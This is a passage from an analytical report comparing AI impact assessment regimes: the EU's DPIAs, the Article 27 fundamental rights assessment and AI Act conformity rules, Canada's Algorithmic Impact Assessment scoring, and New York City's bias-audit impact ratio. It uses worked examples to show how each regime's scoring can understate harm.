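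Interviews with people who build and use AI provide more direct evidence. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), covers AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The agency conducted 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. Announcing the results, FRA (2025) said that AI providers generally knew about risks to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, but many didn't consider the wider implications for fundamental rights.

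One would expect this pattern if people had learned about AI risks from privacy forms, but also if they paid attention to the rights that regulators and courts enforce most visibly. Non-discrimination points towards the second explanation, since it has its own body of law and didn't reach these companies only through the DPIA.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system, to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. This assessment could correct the DPIA's focus on data. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must do one for most of the purposes that the Act lists as high-risk. The duty also covers any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

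An ordinary private employer, such as the supermarket chain, is therefore exempt from the assessment even if its scheduling tool counts as high-risk under the Act. A public hospital that used a high-risk tool to schedule nurses would have to do one.

*Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended text of Article 27, which requires six things. The hospital would describe the work in which it will use the tool, and how long and how often it will use it. It would identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. It would also describe how humans will oversee the tool and what the hospital will do if the risks occur, including how people can complain.

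None of these six items mentions data. The hospital would have to start with nurses, and perhaps with patients on wards that the tool leaves short-staffed, so it would find unstable hours much harder to overlook. The assessment would also cover listed high-risk systems that use no personal data. In other respects, though, Article 27 requires less than the GDPR does.

| | DPIA | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
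|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk | First use of a listed high-risk system by certain deployers |
| Unit of assessment | A processing operation | The use of an AI system in the deployer's work |
| Necessity and proportionality | Required | Not among the six items |
| Views of affected people | Sought where appropriate | Not required |
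| Role of the regulator | Gives advice beforehand if a high risk remains, and can ban the processing | Receives the completed form |

According to *Governing AI Through Assessment* (Masai, Carta and Arnaldi, 2025), the European Parliament wanted a stronger version that would have covered all deployers of high-risk systems and required them to involve representatives of the affected groups as far as possible, including equality bodies and consumer protection agencies. The final law contains neither requirement. Russo Botero and Scott describe what is left as a self-assessment with few procedural demands beyond submitting a form, and fear that it will feed a "tick box culture".

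Under the original Article 27 of the AI Act, the new assessment would "complement" a DPIA that already met some of its requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lets deployers refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or paste them into the new assessment. It also postponed the duty to carry out the assessment until December 2027, so there are no completed Article 27 assessments to study yet.

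It makes sense for a hospital to copy some items from its DPIA, such as the description of a scheduling process. But if it also copied the risk section, its fundamental rights assessment could end up being about leaks and retention periods. The law allows reuse only where the DPIA already meets a requirement of Article 27, so copying that section would be a mistake if the DPIA had left out other serious harms. Someone at the authority that receives the form would have to notice the omission.

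Campaigners disagree about how worrying this is. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that cross-references could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection risks. ECNL was more relieved, because the final law still requires deployers to assess fundamental rights. It reports that some in industry had wanted to abolish the assessment and that DPIAs might in effect have replaced it. ECNL had recommended cross-references in its guide to these assessments, though it too says that DPIAs in practice don't cover fundamental rights comprehensively.

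Much will depend on the official questionnaire, which the amended Article 27 requires the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to produce. It must simplify the task, possibly with an automated tool, and offer the option of referring to the DPIA where relevant. The Commission has asked for comments on a draft in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The hospital is more likely to think about its nurses' hours if the questionnaire asks an open question about harm before it offers a link to the DPIA. If the link comes first, an official in a hurry will probably use it.

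*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries. Data are only one part of the background that a project team writes up, along with the project, its use and its field. The team then works out which rights the system could affect, and involves the people concerned in finding further harms and judging how serious they are. The template for the preliminary risk analysis alone runs to about 130 pages, and few hospitals would complete it for a scheduling tool unless the law required it.

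### Privacy staff take on AI

Companies that adapt the privacy template for AI often also involve the people who already use it. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) reports on research by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that consulted more than 60 companies through a workshop, other meetings and interviews. A growing number were trying to fit AI impact assessments into existing risk processes, including those for privacy, and companies were increasingly putting their chief privacy officers in charge of AI governance. According to *Report on responsible AI and privacy governance* (2023), a web conference held by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, 40% of organisations build algorithmic impact assessments on top of their privacy assessments.

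Both organisations work mainly with privacy professionals, so they probably hear more from companies where the privacy office is strong. They might have missed a bank that runs its AI reviews through the team that checks its statistical models. The two sources are good evidence that the practice is common, but the 40% figure may not apply to companies in general.

Companies have sensible reasons to build AI assessment on their privacy process. A privacy office already has a trigger that stops projects for review, and it is used to sending questions to suppliers. In Hansen and colleagues' survey, 25 of 29 respondents requested information from the outside companies that process data for them. A company that built a new AI process from scratch might spend a year setting it up and assess nothing in the meantime.

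The companies in Berrick's study knew that a privacy process might not be enough. Most considered unintended as well as intended uses of their AI systems, which goes beyond asking whether data serve their stated purpose. Many still found it hard to anticipate all the relevant risks, and Berrick lists how to extend privacy assessments to "non-privacy risks" as an open practical question. Part of the difficulty came from AI itself, because a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that companies would have struggled even with a form designed from scratch.

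Berrick also found that privacy teams usually need support from other departments to handle AI governance. At the supermarket chain, someone from human resources, or better still a shop supervisor, could review the DPIA before anyone signs it.

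## What AI regulation took from product-safety law

The AI Act regulates software much as the EU regulates toys, lifts and medical devices. Before a company sells a high-risk AI system, it must show that the system meets a list of requirements, and usually the company checks this itself. Unlike a DPIA, this procedure also covers systems that use no personal data. It places most of the work on the developer, who is in the best position to change the design. The procedure suits harms caused by a faulty product, but is much less useful against harms an institution causes with a product that works.

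### How the EU regulates a toy

EU product laws share a structure called the New Legislative Framework, which dates from 2008 and builds on an approach from the 1980s. The law on toys, for example, sets essential requirements, which describe the result a manufacturer must achieve. One is that small parts must not choke a young child. The law leaves the size limit to a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Under the toy standard, a tester drops each loose part into a cylinder about as wide as a toddler's throat. If the part fits entirely inside, the toy fails.

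Manufacturers don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but those who do gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer then carries out the conformity assessment. A toymaker that has followed the standards can usually do this alone. Otherwise it must pay an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, to examine the toy. Many medical devices need a notified body even when the manufacturer has followed the standards.

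Finally, the manufacturer signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the rattle, which can then go on sale throughout the EU. National market surveillance authorities can buy one, test it and order a recall. This arrangement works only if engineers can turn the law's goal into a measurement, as they can with choking.

### A benefits tool under the AI Act

Suppose a company develops software that reads housing benefit claims and recommends whether an office should grant, reduce or stop payments. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, mentions benefit applications as a case where it may be hard to tell whether AI has unfairly disadvantaged someone.

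Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a surgical robot, or its use may appear in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. That list includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, so a tool intended for that purpose is high-risk. A tool's intended purpose is the use that the provider (the company that develops and sells it) declares in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Similar software sold only to forecast how many claims a benefits office will receive would probably not be high-risk.

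A provider can also argue that a system on the list doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". That argument would probably fail for the benefits tool, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. Software that transcribes interviews with claimants is a harder case. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, found that people who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about its classification. One interviewee thought a system wasn't high-risk because it processed no personal data, but that test comes from privacy law and the AI Act's list doesn't use it.

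Providers who claim this exemption must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Since the 2026 amendments, the database entry no longer has to include a summary of that reasoning.

The benefits company, however, would have to follow Article 9, which requires a risk management system for as long as the tool exists. The company would have to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It might find that the tool misreads irregular earnings and wrongly cuts payments to people with short-term jobs. It would also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as staff approving every recommendation without reading it. Someone working on a social insurance system told FRA that an official perhaps "just presses the button and accepts" what the AI suggests.

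The company would then reduce the risks, preferably by changing the design. It could retrain the model on better examples of irregular earnings, or send those claims to a caseworker. After testing the tool against measures it had chosen in advance, it would judge whether the remaining risk, called residual risk, was acceptable.

The technical documentation records all this, along with the tool's purpose, design, training data and test results. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. The documentation is for the authorities, and a claimant has no general right to read it.

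For this tool, the company does the conformity assessment alone, even if no harmonised standard exists. It checks its own procedures and documents, signs the declaration and adds the CE mark. Among the uses in Annex III, only some biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need a notified body. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* points out that self-assessment reduces paperwork but could weaken oversight and the protection of rights. A substantial change to the tool normally requires a new assessment.

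After the sale, the company must collect information about how the tool performs and report serious incidents. These include deaths and serious damage to health, which product law would typically cover, but also breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Authorities can order the company to correct the tool or withdraw it from the market.

The weakness is that the provider may not find out about the tool's errors. A claimant who loses money will appeal to the benefits office, which may restore her payments without asking why the tool got her case wrong. The Act requires the office to tell the provider about risks it notices, but staff who treat each appeal as a separate mistake may never notice a pattern.

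### Rights have no safe size

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Gornet and Maxwell's *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024) discusses this definition under the heading of protecting fundamental rights "through product safety tools". The definition works well for product hazards such as choking, but when a right is at stake, a court asks whether the law allows the interference, whether it serves a legitimate aim and whether it is proportionate.

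Those questions can lead to a different answer from a risk score. An office that checks every claimant's bank records interferes with privacy every time, yet the checks may be lawful. An office that stops someone's benefit without giving reasons may violate her rights even if she was owed nothing. The tool's error rate doesn't settle either case. FRA therefore expects providers to assess the risk of interference with a right but leaves the courts to decide whether a violation has occurred.

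Legal scholars raised this problem early. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that, under the 2021 draft of the AI Act, standards bodies without experience of fundamental rights would write the rules that matter most, and providers would then assess their own compliance with them. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit describe the Act as a medley of product-safety law and fundamental rights law, and doubt that the two combine well. In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung also see good reasons to doubt that the Act's legal mechanisms will protect people in practice.

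EDRi's *The role of standards and standardisation processes in the EU's Artificial Intelligence* argued that AI is poorly suited to this kind of technical standard-setting. The network wanted Article 9 itself to settle more of the legal and political parts of risk management. In 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up one from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory about how the AI standards were being written. In a letter to the Commission, the Ombudsman noted that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

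Product law has advantages over rights cases, however. People usually bring a rights case after they have suffered harm, and only if they know what caused it and can afford to sue. Product law requires a provider to assess its tool before anyone's benefits are at stake. If forty offices buy the same tool, one authority can make the provider correct it for all of them, whereas forty separate appeals might each fix a single payment.

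Product law also requires judgments that no measurement can settle. Safety regulators have long required companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means weighing the benefit of a precaution against its cost. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* links acceptable residual risk in the Act to this principle and to proportionality. Several of the people FRA interviewed thought the Act would help providers make better AI.

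Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, calls the law a "realpolitik compromise" between protecting rights and gaining the expected benefits of AI. The legislators rejected a more holistic approach centred on whether AI is acceptable to society. That description seems fair. The critics give good reasons not to treat a CE mark as proof that a tool respects people's rights, but they haven't shown that claimants would be better off without the procedure, which might still catch the error with irregular earnings.

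### Harm from the benefits office

Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or adequate technical information. The limit is sensible because a software company can't run a welfare office, but it excludes many risks.

Suppose the tool correctly identifies households whose income has risen. The office stops their payments the same day, although the law entitles them to a month's notice, and takes four months to hear appeals because it has cut its staff. Some families fall behind on their rent. The tool has no defect, and the company may have nothing to put in its file except advice to check each case before stopping a payment. As a public body, the office would have to do an Article 27 assessment, which could cover the notice period and the appeals. But the company and the office would write separate documents, and each could assume that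 the other had dealt with the problem.

The planned standard on bias has a similar limit. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft covers bias that neither the provider nor the deployer intended, which may come from the data or the algorithm's design. If an office deliberately told the tool to reject anyone without a fixed address, that rule would apparently fall outside the standard, though it might break other laws.

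Legislators have recognised part of this problem. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) states that deployers' actions can also cause bias. The regulation allows deployers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but it does not require them to look for it.

### Models without a single purpose

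Unlike a rattle, which has one obvious use, a large language model can summarise a novel, write software or assess a benefits claim, so its developer can't list every purpose and judge the risks of each. The AI Act therefore regulates these general-purpose models in a separate chapter, according to their capabilities. The Commission has pointed their developers to a code of practice.

The product-safety approach applies again when someone gives a general-purpose AI system a specific job. If a benefits office sets up a general chatbot to decide claims, the office becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a manufacturer's duties. The chatbot's developer must then supply documentation, describe known failures and allow access for testing.

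The developer owes none of this, however, if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave a welfare office responsible for a system it has little means of examining. The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, and this may fill part of the gap.

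### How the standards bodies are handling rights

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the harmonised standards for high-risk AI. Their draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) will fill in the details of Article 9. According to its introduction, it rests on "established principles of product-safety-focused risk management".

The draft takes its definition of a "risk management file" from ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, and its chapters follow nearly the same order. A provider starts from the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, and reduces them. The provider then judges the overall residual risk and keeps collecting information after the sale.

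CEN-CENELEC's draft extends this procedure to fundamental rights, which it covers alongside health and safety throughout. It also excludes risks to the organisation itself, so a provider that follows it can't count a fine or bad publicity as the harm. In this respect, borrowing from product safety has directed attention to the people affected. This could improve on current practice, since FRA found that companies and public bodies concentrate on data protection, technical matters, and legal or business risks.

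The draft, however, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so it has no equivalent of the toy tester's cylinder. An annex discusses how to set such criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is "informative", meaning it offers guidance and imposes no requirements.

The legislators left the question of how much risk is acceptable to the standards bodies, which have passed it to the providers. The standards bodies had a good reason, since no single error rate would make sense for both a benefits tool and an exam-marking tool, or even for two benefits with different appeal procedures. But if the final standard keeps this approach, the presumption of conformity will depend largely on whether a provider has followed the right steps. Two providers could follow them equally carefully and accept very different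 numbers of wrongly reduced benefit payments.

Writing the standards has taken much longer than planned. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed its first vote, according to ETUC. In October 2026 it was published as the first harmonised standard for the Act, while the others were still in development. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of the draft on risk, was open for public comment until 11 November.

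### The delay and the evidence so far

Late standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The rules for uses listed in Annex III, including benefits tools, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) describes the changes as "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems in the first place.

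The high-risk rules will generally cover a system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply even without such a change, but they have until 2 August 2030. A public office could therefore keep using an existing benefits tool for more than three years before the rules apply to it.

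There is therefore little evidence of how these rules work in practice. FRA's interviews, held from summer 2024 to early 2025, show what providers and deployers were doing beforehand. None of those interviewed assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. Of the eight interviewed about public benefits, five raised bias and five raised privacy or data protection without prompting. None mentioned the right to social security, though one mentioned a possible loss of income.

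This looks like attention to familiar harms, but the AI Act's version of the product-safety form can't have caused it, because these organisations weren't yet required to use it. Weak customer demand may also have contributed. One provider told FRA that customers hadn't shown enough interest in fundamental rights to prompt it to develop internal guidelines.

### A small loss for thousands of people

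A provider's own criteria can determine whether a harm counts at all. A common method is a risk matrix, a grid that plots severity against probability. The AI Act's definition of risk fits this format well, although the Act doesn't prescribe it.

In a hypothetical example, a tool assesses 1,000,000 claimants and wrongly cuts benefits by €200 for 0.5% of them. Those 5,000 people lose €1,000,000 in total.

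Now suppose the provider uses the matrix to score the severity and probability of harm to one claimant, each from 1 to 4. A loss below €500 scores 1 for severity, and one between €5,000 and €50,000 scores 3. A probability below 0.1% scores 1, and one between 0.1% and 1% scores 2. The provider multiplies the two scores and treats any result up to 4, out of a possible 16, as minor.

| Invented case | People who lose money | Total loss | Score per person |
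|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 claimants, 0.5% lose €200 | 5,000 | €1,000,000 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| 1,000 claimants, 0.5% lose €200 | 5 | €1,000 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| 1,000,000 claimants, 0.005% lose €20,000 | 50 | €1,000,000 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

All three cases count as minor. The first two get the same score, although their total losses differ by a factor of a thousand, because the score doesn't depend on the number of claimants. The tool in the first case costs each claimant €1 on average, which makes the problem look even smaller.

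The provider could instead score the harm to all claimants together, with a severity of 3 when more than 1,000 people lose money. At an error rate of 0.5%, the tool will almost certainly pass that number among a million claimants, so the probability scores 4. The same tool, with the same errors, then scores 12 out of 16. The Act's definition of risk does not rule out this version.

The severity bands need similar care. A €200 cut is an annoyance for someone with savings but could mean missed rent for someone without them, so a provider might measure the loss as a share of household income. The provider would also need to know how long an error lasts. If the tool repeated the cut every month for a year, each person would lose €2,400 and the total would reach €12 million. Neither version of the matrix would show who the 5,000 people are. To find out whether most of them have irregular earnings,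 the provider would have to compare error rates between groups.

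## How scores and ratios decide what counts as serious

The AI Act lets a company choose the scale on which it rates a harm. Canada and New York City fix the calculation, so anyone can work out how their rules treat a given harm. The Canadian government sets the points for every answer on the Algorithmic Impact Assessment that federal departments complete, and New York City's law on hiring software uses a ratio from American discrimination practice.

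### Points and levels on the Canadian form

As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat divides the form's 65 risk questions into six areas, worth 169 points in total.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
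| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The percentage of those 169 points scored determines the level. Level I ("little to no impact") runs up to 25%, Level II ("moderate") up to 50% and Level III ("high") up to 75%. Anything above that is Level IV ("very high"). In whole points, Level II starts at 43, Level III at 85 and Level IV at 127.

The resulting level determines how much human oversight a system needs. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended, a system at Level I or II can decide cases without direct human involvement. At Level III, a human must make the final decision and the head of the department must approve the system. Level IV needs approval from the Treasury Board itself. Systems at Level II and above also need review by a qualified expert, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide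 to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

Officials set the points by judging how significant each question is compared with the others, two of the tool's managers told Kaye for *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024). Their account doesn't mention any attempt to derive the weights from records of harm. The weights are public, though, because the Government of Canada publishes the tool's code, which includes each weight in the name of the answer. For example, "item1-3" is an answer worth three points.

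Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance tool shows the scores from an older version of the form. The tool received four points for using personal data, four for drawing on several data sources and four for connecting to other IT systems. The department rated five kinds of effect, including those on people's rights, health and economic interests, as "little to no impact", and each of those answers added one point. Connecting to other IT systems therefore added almost as many points as the five ratings together.

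### Grave effects from a simple system

If a system scores all 52 points for impact and none anywhere else, officials have rated its effects on rights, health and income as very high and its decisions as irreversible. But 52 out of 169 is 31%, which puts the system in Level II, "moderate". The directive describes Level IV decisions by how grave they are, saying they often have "irreversible and perpetual" effects, but the score also depends on how complicated the software and its data are.

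A system that scores zero on either data or impact can't reach Level IV, the top level. Even with full marks on everything else, it would get 114 points (67%) with a zero on data or 117 points (69%) with a zero on impact. To reach Level IV, a system can drop no more than 42 points across the whole form.

Real systems probably can't have profiles this extreme. Software that decides somebody's benefits can hardly avoid using personal data, and on the older form even a mild answer, such as that the federal government controls the data, added a point. The invented comparison below is fairer because it uses middling scores. The first system is a simple rule that closes a disability claim if a document is missing after 30 days. The second is a machine-learning model that uses data from five departments to choose which grant applicants get a phone call offering help.

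| Risk area | Rule that closes claims | Model that offers help |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 14 | 12 |
| System | 7 | 12 |
| Algorithm | 3 | 13 |
| Decision | 1 | 3 |
| Impact | 46 | 18 |
| Data | 12 | 42 |
| Total | 83 (49%, Level II) | 100 (59%, Level III) |

The rule could leave a disabled person without an income, yet it gets the lower level. The 2023 directive would let the rule close claims without a human making the final decision.

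In the decision area, officials answer one question by ticking every field the decision touches, such as health, immigration or policing. There are eight boxes and eight points, and the employment insurance tool received one point for ticking social assistance, so each box is probably worth one. If so, a system that only helps decide asylum claims would receive a single point there. Officials also report scale as the proportion of clients the system will cover, so the answer is the same for a programme that runs all of its 300 clients through the software as for one that does so with three million.

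Only some of the 55 data points can be treated as a leftover from privacy law, though. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists data-section questions about whether the training data represent the clients, whether biases in them could lead to discrimination, and whether the department checks that personal information is accurate. A wrong entry in any of these could deprive someone of a benefit. Other questions in the section are closer to a privacy or IT review, such as the security classification of the data, who collected them, and whether the system connects to others. The document doesn't give the questions' weights, so it doesn't show how the 55 points divide between the two kinds.

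There is also a decent argument for giving points for complexity. Officials may struggle to trace an error in a model that combines five datasets, so expert review could be more useful there than for a one-line rule. But severity and complexity are different problems, and adding their scores together lets a low score on one offset a high score on the other. The government could avoid this by setting a minimum level, for example by putting any system with a "very high" effect on people's rights at Level III or above.

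The tool could also show the scores separately, as an early version did. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* listed five scores beside the final result: impact on individuals and entities, impact on government institutions, data management, procedural fairness and complexity. For the claims rule, it would have shown a high score for impact on individuals and entities and a low one for complexity.

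### When nobody knows the answer

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials to "select the lowest score option" if they don't know the answer to a question. On the question about health and well-being, that option is "little to no impact". An official who doesn't know how a system affects people's health therefore gives the same answer as one who studied it and found little or no impact.

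The rule can change a system's level. Suppose a department is sure of answers worth 83 points but can't answer several other questions, which would add anywhere from 0 to 20 points. It must record 83 points (49%), which puts the system at Level II. The true score could be as high as 103 (61%), which would put it at Level III.

This scoring rule favours risks that somebody has already documented. The IT office can look up a security classification in a minute, but there is nowhere to look up whether repeated wrong letters from a benefits office will make claimants ill, and a department that never studies the question keeps its lower score. The rule has no obvious model in the environmental, privacy or product-safety procedures, so it supports the idea that measurable harms get more attention, but not that borrowing is the cause.

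The secretariat may have had practical reasons. Departments first complete the form at the start of the design phase, when much is still unknown, and a rule to assume the worst could put a harmless system at Level IV. They complete it again before launch, when testing should have resolved some of the unknowns. The same instruction is strict on the questions about safeguards, where the lowest option earns the least credit.

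The form now lets departments answer "Unsure" when asked whether the training data are representative and whether they are biased, with a space to explain why, so the public can at least see when a department didn't know. But the questions about rights, health and income still offer only the four levels of impact, and the general instruction still applies to them. Publishing a range, such as "49% to 61%" in the example above, would be more honest because it would show that the level depends on things the department hasn't found out.

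### The discount for safeguards

The form's 41 questions about safeguards are worth 75 points. A department that scores at least 60 points (80%) on them can take 15% off its risk score. The secretariat calls the score before the deduction the raw impact score and the score after it the current score.

A raw score of 88 is 52% of 169, which is Level III. A 15% deduction lowers it to 74.8, or 44%, which is Level II. The deduction changes the level for any raw score from 43 to 49, from 85 to 99, or from 127 to 149. Under the 2023 directive, a department scoring from 85 to 99 could earn the deduction with audit trails, bias tests and privacy protections, and would then, strangely, no longer need a human to make the final decision.

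The reduction is also all or nothing, with a threshold of 60 points. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 75 points, so a department that consulted nobody, inside or outside government, could still collect the other 65 and qualify. In the first version of the form, completed during the design phase, most of the questions concern what the department *will* do, so the early result may rest on promises.

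One sentence in the secretariat's guidance seems to contradict this. After describing the measures that the directive requires at each level, the guidance states that "their implementation does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". That sentence probably applies only to those measures, so a department already at Level III can't move down by carrying out what Level III requires, unless it completes a new assessment. The discount comes earlier, from answers on the form.

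An issue in the tool's public GitHub repository supports this reading. In it, a user suggested translating the percentages into points and gave the levels as ranges of the current score, after any deduction. Departments do use the deduction. Public Services and Procurement Canada published a result with a raw score of 54 and a current score of 46, though that system would have been at Level II with either score.

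### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, addresses only one kind of harm, bias. Employers may not use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

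The main result of the audit is the impact ratio. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest share. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75.

This calculation comes from the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies set out in guidelines on employee selection in 1978. The agencies generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", so a ratio of 0.75 would have counted. The tool would have had to select 32% of the women to reach 0.8. An employer below that threshold then had to show that its test was related to the job. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap could still matter if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might mean little if only a few people had applied.

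Local Law 144 kept the ratio but attached no consequences to a low one. The city sets no pass mark, and an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 doesn't have to change the tool or justify it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected candidate's lawyer could use the published figure to start building a case. Kaye warns more generally that taking legal concepts such as disparate impact out of context and simplifying them has proved a flawed way to remove bias from AI.

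### What a good ratio can hide

The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, so it should detect a tool that treats Black women worse than both Black men and white women. It doesn't cover age, disability, religion, pregnancy or sexual orientation, so a video-interview tool that marks down everyone with a stammer could get a perfect result. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes statistical sense, but the smallest groups may get no figure.

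A tool can also treat every group equally badly. If it picked 10% of applicants at random, every ratio would be close to 1, even though it would reject most of the best candidates. The ratio also doesn't account for the personal data a tool collects, or for people who didn't apply because they saw that software would judge them.

Even for sex and race, the ratio says little about how many people lose out. The table compares two equally large groups of applicants.

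| Selected in each group | Impact ratio | Difference per 1,000 applicants in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 4% | 0.75 | 10 people |
| 30% and 40% | 0.75 | 100 people |
| 72% and 90% | 0.80 | 180 people |

Under the four-fifths rule, the first tool has a problem and the third doesn't, although the gap in the third case is 18 times as large. The result also depends on whether the ratio compares selections or rejections. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio of selection rates is 0.75, which falls below the four-fifths threshold. The same tool rejects 70% of women and 60% of men, and dividing the smaller rejection rate by the larger gives 0.86, which looks acceptable.

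Pooling data can hide a disparity. City rules allow an audit to combine records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to each of two companies. At the first, the tool selects 20 women and 40 men, a ratio of 0.5. At the second, it selects 60 women and 40 men. The combined total is 80 of 200 women and 80 of 200 men, a ratio of 1, so the audit would not show women at the first company that the tool selected them at half the rate of men.

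Some tools give each candidate a score without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 240 of 500 women and 260 of 500 men do, the ratio is 0.92. But if an employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 10 of them are women and 40 are men, the ratio among those interviewed is 0.25.

All these problems have known remedies, such as reporting the number of people affected, testing each employer's data separately, and using the employer's actual cut-off. An auditor could add them voluntarily, but the law's definition of a bias audit gives a vendor no particular reason to pay for them.

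### Who publishes an audit

Most employers seem not to have published an audit report. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers didn't conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only to software that replaces human judgment or "substantially" assists it, so a company can claim exemption by saying that its recruiters only glance at the score. An outsider can't tell such a company from one that uses no software or one that is ignoring the law.

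Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may treat these groups fairly evenly, or employers that got bad results may have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't apply to it. The eighteen reports can't show which explanation is right, because they come only from employers that chose to publish.

The city hasn't done much to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance. The state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144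 Explained* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. All three firms may make money from helping with compliance, so their warnings that enforcement will soon get tougher call for some caution.

What the ratio misses has probably mattered less to most New York job applicants than the law's weak enforcement and loose criteria for requiring an audit, because a better formula wouldn't help someone whose employer never commissions one.

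Illinois, by contrast, has a Human Rights Act that since January 2026 has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An employer there can be liable whatever ratio an auditor calculates, although someone still has to notice the discrimination and prove it. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a broader study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including those for hiring, affect employees.

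## What people notice when they fill in a template, and what finished assessments leave out

The design of a form suggests which harms its users might miss, but not whether they do miss them. To find out, researchers have asked people about their worries before and after they filled in a form, and have compared a finished assessment with what people affected by the system wrote online.

### Three forms in one classroom

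The closest thing to an experiment is *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, in which Nari Johnson and Hoda Heidari had 38 students fill in real forms for imaginary products. The students knew some machine learning and were taking an elective on the social and ethical side of AI. They did the exercise on Zoom during one 80-minute class in March 2023.

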